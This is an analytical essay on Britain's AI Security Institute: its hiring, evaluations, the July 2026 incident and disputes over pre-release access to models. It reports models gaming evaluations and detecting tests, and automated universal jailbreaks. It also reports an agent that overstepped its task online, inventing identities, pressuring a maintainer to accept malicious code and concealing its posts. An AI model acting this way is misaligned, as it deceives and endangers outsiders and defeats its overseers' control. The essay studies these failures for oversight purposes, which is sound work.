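AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, at all four levels of difficulty. On a simulated company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that hadn't been among the best even then. So the four-to-seven-month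 range slightly understates how far behind V4-Pro is, and the gap seems wider for long attacks than for short exercises. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such exercises.

Other estimates from 2026 are close to this range. In October, Epoch AI put the gap on cyber at six to seven months. It also found that the lag across general abilities had averaged four months since January. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each leading open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177.

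All of these figures may understate how far the followers are behind. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret, which suggests that some open models do better on familiar questions than their general ability would predict. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical lag at 6 to 18 months. AISI's tasks are private, so familiarity with the questions is less likely to distort its estimate, but it compared GLM-5.2 with models from before two closed systems made unusually large jumps in April 2026. Raschka notes that labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. The lag behind a lab's best internal model is therefore probably longer than any of these figures.

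Even a year would be a short monopoly on know-how, and the followers had far fewer resources than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

Labs can catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproved. American labs want Washington to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

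Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, also limits the comparison with lasers. A physicist who bought a working laser still had to find out how to build one, whereas a good model's answers can help train another model. Developers can therefore get some of the know-how from the product itself, without meeting the people who built it.

Z.ai's example does not show that a ministry could do the same. CAISI, the US testing centre, noted that Z.ai began releasing its models in March 2021, earned $105 million in 2025 and had a market value of $65 billion by July 2026. A company like that can hire whom it likes, pay them in shares and put five years of continuous practice into a single product. Public bodies can train models too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and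 released all of it, including the data. That is an achievement, but the Swiss model has never been near the frontier.

Developers can also copy a model's abilities without copying the safety work that goes with them. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of the open models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. Rivals have shown that they can learn to build powerful models, but not that they know how to make them safe or have tried very hard to do so.

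Open weights help governments most by letting their researchers practise. Anybody can download a model some months behind the frontier, look inside it, retrain it and try to break it without a lab's permission. AISI already uses open weights for some of its safety research. This work won't teach its staff everything a lab's engineers know, but they no longer have to study powerful models only from the outside.

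### Judging without building

If a government never learns to build a frontier model, whether that matters depends on what kind of knowledge judging the risk requires. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), by Collins and Robert Evans, distinguishes contributory from interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently, which people acquire by talking at length with those who do it.

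Collins tested this on himself in 2006. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing any of their physics. He and a physicist in the field answered the same questions, none of which required mathematics, and nine other specialists tried to tell from the answers which was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins.

An official with this kind of expertise couldn't train a frontier model, but she could read a lab's safety report, notice that the testers had stopped at 2.5 million tokens, and ask whether the success rate was still rising then. If it was, she would know that the score was only a lower limit and could insist on a larger test before the model's release. She would need regular contact with people who build models, though, and a government that keeps its distance from the labs would struggle to train her.

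Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, doubts that this will be enough for long. Rost, who runs a research institute on governing superintelligence, compared six arrangements for overseeing AI, from software used in criminal sentencing to the labs' voluntary commitments. With the simpler systems, the main obstacle was secrecy, which mandatory disclosure would largely remove. With frontier models, disclosure may not help. Rost points to evidence that models can recognise a test with close to 80% accuracy and change their behaviour. Tests also can't prove that a model lacks an ability, only that it has one. Rost argues that interactional expertise "starts to run out" at this point, because a regulator could discuss test results fluently with developers and still learn little from them.

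The worry about testing is well founded. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Rost acknowledges that the paper's broader pattern is less secure, because one person rated all six cases and the arrangements for overseeing the most capable systems are also the newest and weakest. Weak institutions could therefore explain much of what looks like the effect of more capable models.

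Rost's use of the distinction also has a gap, because testing is a skill of its own. AISI's researchers may have only interactional expertise in building models, but they break safeguards and design evaluations themselves. In June 2026, AISI published some of this know-how in an engineering playbook, which covers topics such as where to run untrusted code and how to track the calls that testers make to a lab's model. A new agency could start from the playbook, though if Collins is right, it would learn faster with someone from AISI present.

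The best reply to Rost, however, is that if humans could no longer understand a model, neither could the labs. The expertise argument depends on the labs knowing what a model will do, and in this case they would know only how to train it. Rost makes much the same point, writing that the question would then be whether anyone can govern, rather than whether experts should.

A defender of the labs can answer that the labs would be the last to stop understanding their models, because they can see inside a model, change it and observe what happens. That is a strong argument for listening to them but a weaker one for letting them decide alone, because the decision to stop doesn't always require such knowledge. Rost observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a system's internal design. A regulator who used that power carelessly would do the harm that step 3 of the expertise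 argument predicts. But a rule could put the burden on the lab by barring it from releasing a model if neither the lab nor an independent tester can show what the model is able to do.

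## How Britain built a technical institute inside government

AISI grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, told Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in an interview that The Star reprinted. The government was hearing about the danger from the companies creating it, and had hardly anyone who could check their claims. The Civil Service Commission reported in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that the skills AISI needed "could not be found across government".

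The British government set up an AI taskforce in 2023. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the permanent AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers admitted they had been taken by surprise and compared the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States.

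### From 23 researchers to 100

The AI Security Institute's dated updates and its parent department's annual report make it possible to reconstruct how long each step took.

| Date | Step | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Institute launches and evaluations begin | 0 |
| February 2024 | 23 new researchers have joined since October; testing of unreleased models has begun | 3 |
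| May 2024 | Technical team passes 30; first test results published | 6 |
| November 2024 | Joint pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model with the US institute | 12 |
| December 2025 | First report on trends across two years of tests | 25 |
| March 2026 | More than 100 technical staff; more than 30 models tested | 28 |

The March 2026 entry is dated to the end of the annual report's financial year, so AISI may have reached 100 somewhat earlier. Even so, it took about three months to start and roughly two years to build a large team.

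Over those two years, models' success rate on cyber tasks that AISI rates as apprentice level rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that calls for up to ten years of experience. This partly supports the second step of the expertise argument, that governments can't catch up in time, because AISI was still hiring while the models it studied were improving this quickly.

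But the early tests were still useful. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* could describe how fast abilities were growing only because the institute had been testing models since November 2023. A government that waited to start testing until it had 100 researchers would have had no earlier results to compare against.

But AISI's forecasts have quickly become outdated. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By May 2026 it had found that the rate had increased and that recent models had exceeded even its earlier trends. Anyone who had planned defences around the December figure would have been late. AISI did at least find and publish the error itself.

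Published figures disagree on the size and budget of the AI Security Institute (AISI), but the annual report resolves most of the differences. DSIT (2026) reports over 100 technical staff. The Star's "roughly 100 employees" is therefore probably a count of the technical team, because AISI also has policy, operations and strategy staff. Another figure, about 250 people, could be right for the whole organisation. The figure of 100 is better for comparing AISI with the researchers at a lab.

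The department's research budget includes £240 million for AISI from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million (about $80 million) a year. AISI's website gives £66 million a year, which may refer to a different year or include money from elsewhere. The £360 million total in The Star must cover a longer period. The two totals would be consistent if the government had already committed about £120 million since 2023, which is plausible because Sunak originally promised £100 million.

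### Hiring outside the normal rules

British law normally requires civil servants to be hired through fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule, that it could not recruit that way because the people it wanted were used to starting a new job about a week after applying.

Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the commission exempt an appointment when the needs of the civil service justify it. The commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives two typical reasons. Sometimes the government needs specialists only briefly, such as statisticians for a census, and sometimes it "simply struggles to recruit" in a field such as AI.

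The commission took a new approach with AISI, approving a class of appointments in advance instead of judging each one separately. AISI could hire a small number of people for certain types of role, provided that each went through several technical and behavioural interviews and that AISI reported regularly on its appointments. When the reports were satisfactory, the commission raised the limit. It has since offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

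Some of the posts were senior. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing, on a 24-month temporary appointment, and its head of alignment.

This is encouraging for other governments because Britain did not need a new law. The power to make exceptions already existed, and AISI had to persuade a regulator to use it in bulk. But the arrangement has drawbacks. Temporary appointments add to AISI's turnover, and skipping open competition makes it easier for managers to hire people they know, which is a danger in a field where so many candidates come from the same few companies. The commission publishes the more senior exceptions partly for this reason. The commission's account does not give the number of hires or how long they took, so the main evidence that the scheme worked is AISI's growth and statements by the two organisations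 that designed it.

AISI filled its top posts with people from the labs and the intelligence services. Its leaders have included Jade Leung from OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and Adam Beaumont, an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. This mix suits the job, which requires knowledge of both models and attackers.

Ian Hogarth came from investing. He told the New York Times that selling his Anthropic shares "wasn't a trivial decision" because he had a mortgage. A government can't base its recruitment policy on people willing to give up large amounts of money.

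Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI highly effective and credit it with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower pay. They describe its technical staff as its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. An institute of this size has at most a few dozen people in each specialism, so a handful of departures could leave it unable to test for a particular danger.

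### The Mythos Preview evaluation

AISI published its best-known result in April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

The evaluation used capture-the-flag challenges, which test separate skills, and simulated networks called cyber ranges, which test whether a model can combine those skills over a long attack. Mythos Preview continued the upward trend on the challenges but improved significantly on the cyber ranges. The difference matters because a criminal who breaks into one machine still has to find out what else is on the network, get further access and reach something valuable.

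The most demanding simulation was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster than a skilled human, according to The Star. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within weeks of Mythos Preview and described it as the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from beginning to end. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders only a little time before a rival had a similar model.

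AISI produced an independent assessment in only six days, which counters the claim that governments are always too slow. Its independence also mattered. A company that announces a model too dangerous to release is making a frightening claim that also advertises the model, so outsiders had good reason to want someone else to check. Security experts cited AISI's results widely. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from its work, as reported in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

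However, the evaluation did not decide whether the public got the model. Anthropic had announced its restrictions before AISI published anything. If AISI had concluded that even the limited release was a mistake, it could have said so, but it had no legal power to stop the release.

### Safeguards, and what the labs fixed

AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Four AISI experts demonstrated their methods for the New York Times article. A chatbot refused to explain how to make a biological weapon. The team then used its own software to send thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually gave detailed instructions. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot.

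In February 2026, AISI described an automated way of producing universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. The method worked even against the best-defended systems. Given results like these, a lab's assurance that its model refuses dangerous requests applies when users ask normally, but is little evidence of how the model will respond to a determined attacker.

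AISI's red team eventually broke through the safeguards of every system it tested, but it would be more useful to know how long each one held out. The team consists of full-time specialists with custom tools, and a safeguard that holds them up for days will stop most amateurs. Obtaining instructions is also easier than carrying them out, though this gap is narrowing. AISI's trends report found that models helped people without expertise succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them.

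The clearest evidence on whether the labs act on AISI's findings comes from Xander Davies, who leads its red team. After his team defeated the safeguards on OpenAI's chatbot, it shared the results with the company. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," he said of the labs, adding that they strengthen their systems together with AISI. By September 2025 AISI had continuing voluntary projects of this kind with OpenAI and Anthropic. By July 2026 it was also attacking the monitors that labs use internally to catch their models misbehaving. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's testing before release has identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

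These examples all involve safeguards, which a lab can often patch without losing a sale. Davies did not describe a case in which a lab delayed or cancelled a release because of AISI's findings. Such a case would be a much harder test of AISI's influence, since the lab would have to give up money on the advice of a body it is free to ignore.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how well the repairs work. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. It has good reason to, because a public list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers. But this leaves the public relying on AISI's word, much as people relied on the labs' word, which AISI was created to stop.

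The depth of its access is also uncertain. AISI says on its website that it has privileged access to the labs' "development approaches", but The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the labs describe their methods in general terms and withhold the details. Those details hardly matter for breaking safeguards, but they matter more for working out why a model behaves badly, which became an urgent question in the summer of 2026.

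### The July 2026 incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the researchers running the test were reading their AI agents' activity records. One agent had proposed a malicious change to a real, public software project. AISI stopped all related tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

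The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the experiment. To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, the researchers ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. They gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

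In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond its task. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

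About one in five of the Mythos 5 runs went wrong, but this is a poor estimate of how often the model would do such things elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions during a single long effort. It also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project, from which it might have spread to other people's software. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people in the hope that they, or their AI coding tools, would run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change. AISI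 has found no real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI believes the agent behaved this way because it was trying to finish its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, and a nearly impossible task may push a model towards more extreme methods. But the agent behaved the same way in other runs, where the instructions were correct. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out in its summary of the technical report that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. AISI had assumed that models trained to behave well would not need to be told.

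AISI does not know when the agent understood that its targets were real, or whether it thought they were part of the exercise. This affects how worrying the episode is, because an agent that knowingly manipulates a stranger to win a game has worse values than one that mistakes the stranger for part of the game. But both agents are equally dangerous to the stranger, and a tester has to contain both.

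AISI's assessment of its own competence was mixed. It called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and noted that its procedures had caught the problem. It also accepted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch the agents as they worked.

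That verdict is fair but perhaps a little generous, because AISI had some warning. In April it had reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures. On 21 July it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. OpenAI disclosed its own security incident the same day, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that AISI has compared the two. None of these events involved AISI's agents deceiving members of the public, but together they were a reason to restrict internet access before the runs that began on 25 July.

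Anthropic, like AISI, has failed to keep a model contained during testing, even though its staff knew the most about the model. This makes it hard to accept that governments should not handle such models at all. Anthropic reviewed its records and confirmed four incidents in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

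The incident does show a risk of outside testing. Each new tester adds a place where a powerful model runs with its filters off, and a badly run laboratory could cause the harm it exists to prevent. AISI stresses that these conditions differ from those in which the public uses AI. That is less reassuring for Mythos 5, which iTnews reports Anthropic supplies to invited customers without the safety filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

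In response, AISI scanned around 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, told GitHub and the people affected, and planned an independent review by METR. It is adding finer internet access controls and monitoring that can block an agent in the middle of a run, and it now designs tests on the assumption that a model may try to exceed its task. It also followed up the accident with an experiment, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind more often than earlier OpenAI models, this time only in simulations. Doing that within two months required real technical skill.

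It was slower to respond to Parliament. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI and had waited almost two months for confirmation. The delay overlapped with the investigation, which may excuse some of it. But part of the case for testing by government is that elected politicians can question the testers, which requires the testers to make themselves available.

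### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Burnham published it the next day and quoted it to a parliamentary committee.

The directors worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed AI's abilities could, on the current course, grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although they remained "highly uncertain". They saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

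*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the directors as saying there are "no known methods" for making a model act consistently as its developers intend. If they are right, the labs don't have such methods either. That would weaken the first step of the expertise argument where the risk is most serious.

Some of the letter's evidence came from the labs. The letter cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding stock. It also cited Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its research and development work. AISI can test a finished model, but it has to take the companies' word for how they use AI internally, which is where self-improvement would begin. Hiring more testers or paying them better would not solve this problem, because they would still need to be given the right to inspect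 that internal use.

Burnham called the situation a "dangerous tipping point". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain leads in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". Its four principles are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers' work, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

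Burnham asked the labs to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but the announcement describes no new duty to hand over a model for testing. Its one bill, on cyber security, covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. Three years after Sunak had said that companies should not mark their own homework, Britain had built an institute capable of testing the labs' models, but the testing was still voluntary.

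The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The government has not said how it will divide the new money, so AISI's share could be anything from a small supplement to more than the £240 million it was already due over four years.

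## When Britain's testers lost early access to new models

AISI has no legal power to make a lab share a model, so a lab can refuse without breaking any rule. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving AISI that power would take legislation.

At the 2023 summit, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies signed a non-binding agreement to let partner governments test their models before release, according to Tech Monitor. By April 2024, some companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI judged a model risky, according to a Verge article copied on The Verge Today. The government had no power to block or withdraw a model, whatever the tests found.

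The government also kept quiet about which labs were cooperating. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on its testing, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. This discretion probably helps keep the labs willing to cooperate, but it also shields any lab that refuses access from public embarrassment, which is the main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise.

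### What a tester can see

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded paper for the defence think tank RUSI, uses three levels to describe testers' access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and may let the tester train the model further. White-box access includes everything, such as the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the model's internal activity as it works, its training data and the developer's own documents. The paper deals with private evaluators, but the levels apply equally to government testers.

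If a model refuses to write an attack on hospital software, someone using the public version learns only that the safeguards stopped that request. With the safeguards off, a tester can find out whether the model can write the attack. If it still fails, access to the weights may help show whether it lacks the ability or is deliberately underperforming. Training records could show whether the test questions were in its training data.

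AISI has had access to more than Anthropic's public models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations the public never saw, and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the filters that spot dangerous requests. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

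| What the tester gets | What it can show | Does AISI get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The public version | How the product treats ordinary users, and whether its safeguards can be broken | Yes, like any customer |
| A version with safeguards off | What the model can do when nothing stops it | Yes, when the lab agrees |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether a model that fails a test is unable or holding back | Not among the items Ticong lists |
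| Training details | Why a model behaves as it does, and whether it had seen the test before | No, according to The Star |
| Models used only inside the lab | Dangers that arise before any release, such as AI speeding up AI research | In part: it has tested models in development, but relies on the labs' reports about internal use |

The labs have a legitimate reason for guarding the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside testing, including theft and access that continues after the test ends. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has warned that the labs' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. A second copy in London would give thieves another target. Testers could avoid that by inspecting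 the weights on the lab's own machines, but they would then depend on the lab to run those machines properly.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, alongside Fable 5.1. As before, it restricted Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to vetted users. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the FT's claim that this had never happened with a major model. That claim is hard to check because ministers won't say what AISI receives. AISI did test the previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their launch, according to Quartz (2026).

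Fable 5.1 was on general sale, so AISI could still attack its safeguards from the outside. But without access to Mythos 5.1, it was less able to measure what the model would do with fewer restrictions.

AISI lost early access only weeks after reporting Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in its July tests. Anthropic's own simulations suggested that the new model behaved better, with severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that these simulations don't predict real-world behaviour. Having caught the original problem, AISI was well placed to check the improvement, but it had no chance to do so before the release. Later testing can still find faults, as Ticong notes, but too late for the lab to fix them before launch.

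Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the company announced that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for the time being, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible". The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

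A fuller explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House, through its Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior US official, cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), said the administration wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. The official also said that the labs were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report the next day, and both labs declined to comment.

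The security reason makes sense, because a government that learns that a model can break into its computers will want to repair them before anyone else, even an ally, gets the model. The claim of a consistent policy is harder to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless US agencies had already finished their own tests.

Going second can also mean getting no access before release. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. If a lab launches a model as soon as the American review ends, British testers get it only when it is already on sale.

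Butcher writes that the White House's instruction also prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but it is plausible. According to The Next Web, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, did not have Mythos 5.1 either. Its lack of access fits an American restriction better than a quarrel between Anthropic and Britain.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story and 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology executives together. Washington offered no explanation, and President Trump's representatives did not immediately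 answer questions from Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The same experts without the models

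The AI Security Institute still had the people and methods to test the new models when it lost early access to them. On 28 September, in the middle of the dispute, it published its study of Astra's simulated attacks. A law can grant the access it lacked.

The American testers went first, although Britain's AISI was better equipped. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, The Next Web reports. The Americans had priority because the labs are in the United States. American testers know more about their own government's computer systems, which is a good reason to give them early access but doesn't justify making Britain wait.

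A government had asked the labs to hold the models back, so it would be unfair to treat the episode as proof that labs abuse their discretion. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, responded to the first reports by saying that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. He was right that the arrangement was weak, but if the White House was already behind the decision, a more public-spirited lab might have done the same.

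### Whether a British law would work

The White House's role also makes a legal solution harder. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the Mythos 5.1 report "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Foreign institutes that depend on early access to American models can then look like attempts to govern American technology from abroad. In his view, a British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years is "unserious".

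Parliament would struggle to make a company in San Francisco hand over a model it doesn't offer in Britain. It could more easily make testing a condition of selling to British customers. Such a rule might have missed Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations, but it could have covered Fable 5.1. Since both are the same underlying model, a carefully written law could require the lab to provide a version with the safeguards off. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be easier to compel.

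A British duty would also change the effect of an informal request from Washington. In September the labs could agree to the request without breaking any law. If British law had required them to share the models, the White House might have had to issue a binding order to stop them. In June it showed that it was willing to go that far by using export restrictions to cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Faced with conflicting orders, an American lab would almost certainly obey its own government, and British customers would have to wait for the model or go without it.

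A law could therefore end AISI's dependence on the labs' goodwill, but not on Washington's. It would still be useful, because a lab may have commercial reasons to refuse a test even when no government objects. But Britain's own desire for the models would limit Parliament's bargaining power.

Another objection is that compelled access may be less useful than willing help. Some of the most useful things Anthropic shared, such as unfinished safeguards and classifier data, are hard to list in a statute. A reluctant company could send the legal minimum at the last moment and route every question through its lawyers. Hurel and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice asks for "sufficient access" for outside evaluators, a phrase researchers still find ambiguous. The Tony Blair Institute argues that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical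 body.

These are good reasons to write the law carefully. It could guarantee a minimum, such as access to a version of the model without safeguards, enough computing time and several weeks for testing before release, and leave the labs free to offer more. They would still have reasons to do so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", and CEPA, a think tank, notes that government institutes have national security information that the labs lack. Another authority could enforce the duty by demanding the model, leaving AISI to test it. This fits the Tony Blair Institute's own proposal for a narrow law on frontier AI safety that leaves details such as model access to properly resourced authorities.

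### British proposals for a legal right of access

Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. Later that year Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the voluntary testing agreements were working but needed legal force. He promised a bill in that parliamentary session to make the agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, independent of his department. Two years later, AISI is still part of the department and the agreements are still voluntary.

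Ministers have since been less definite. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the technology minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays, which a medical regulator can judge, but it works less well for a frontier model that could help attack both hospitals and banks, because none of the regulators overseeing its uses is responsible for deciding whether the model is safe to release. When another MP asked in May 2026 whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, the minister mentioned "ongoing conversations on further policy", as Westminster Brief records.

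The proposals that emerged during the autumn dispute did not fill the gap. Narayan prepared a speech for 12 October warning that the labs could not be left to regulate themselves. But according to Butcher, the amendments he planned to announce to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make companies that run critical infrastructure follow tighter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a bill that would prohibit developing superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor and restrict possible precursors. It is a private member's bill, and these seldom become law without government support.

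ControlAI, which drafted Sobel's bill, has also proposed making AISI an independent regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, focuses instead on preparing for emergencies. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it wants the government to secure access to information about threats from frontier AI and to have strong powers to direct the response to an incident.

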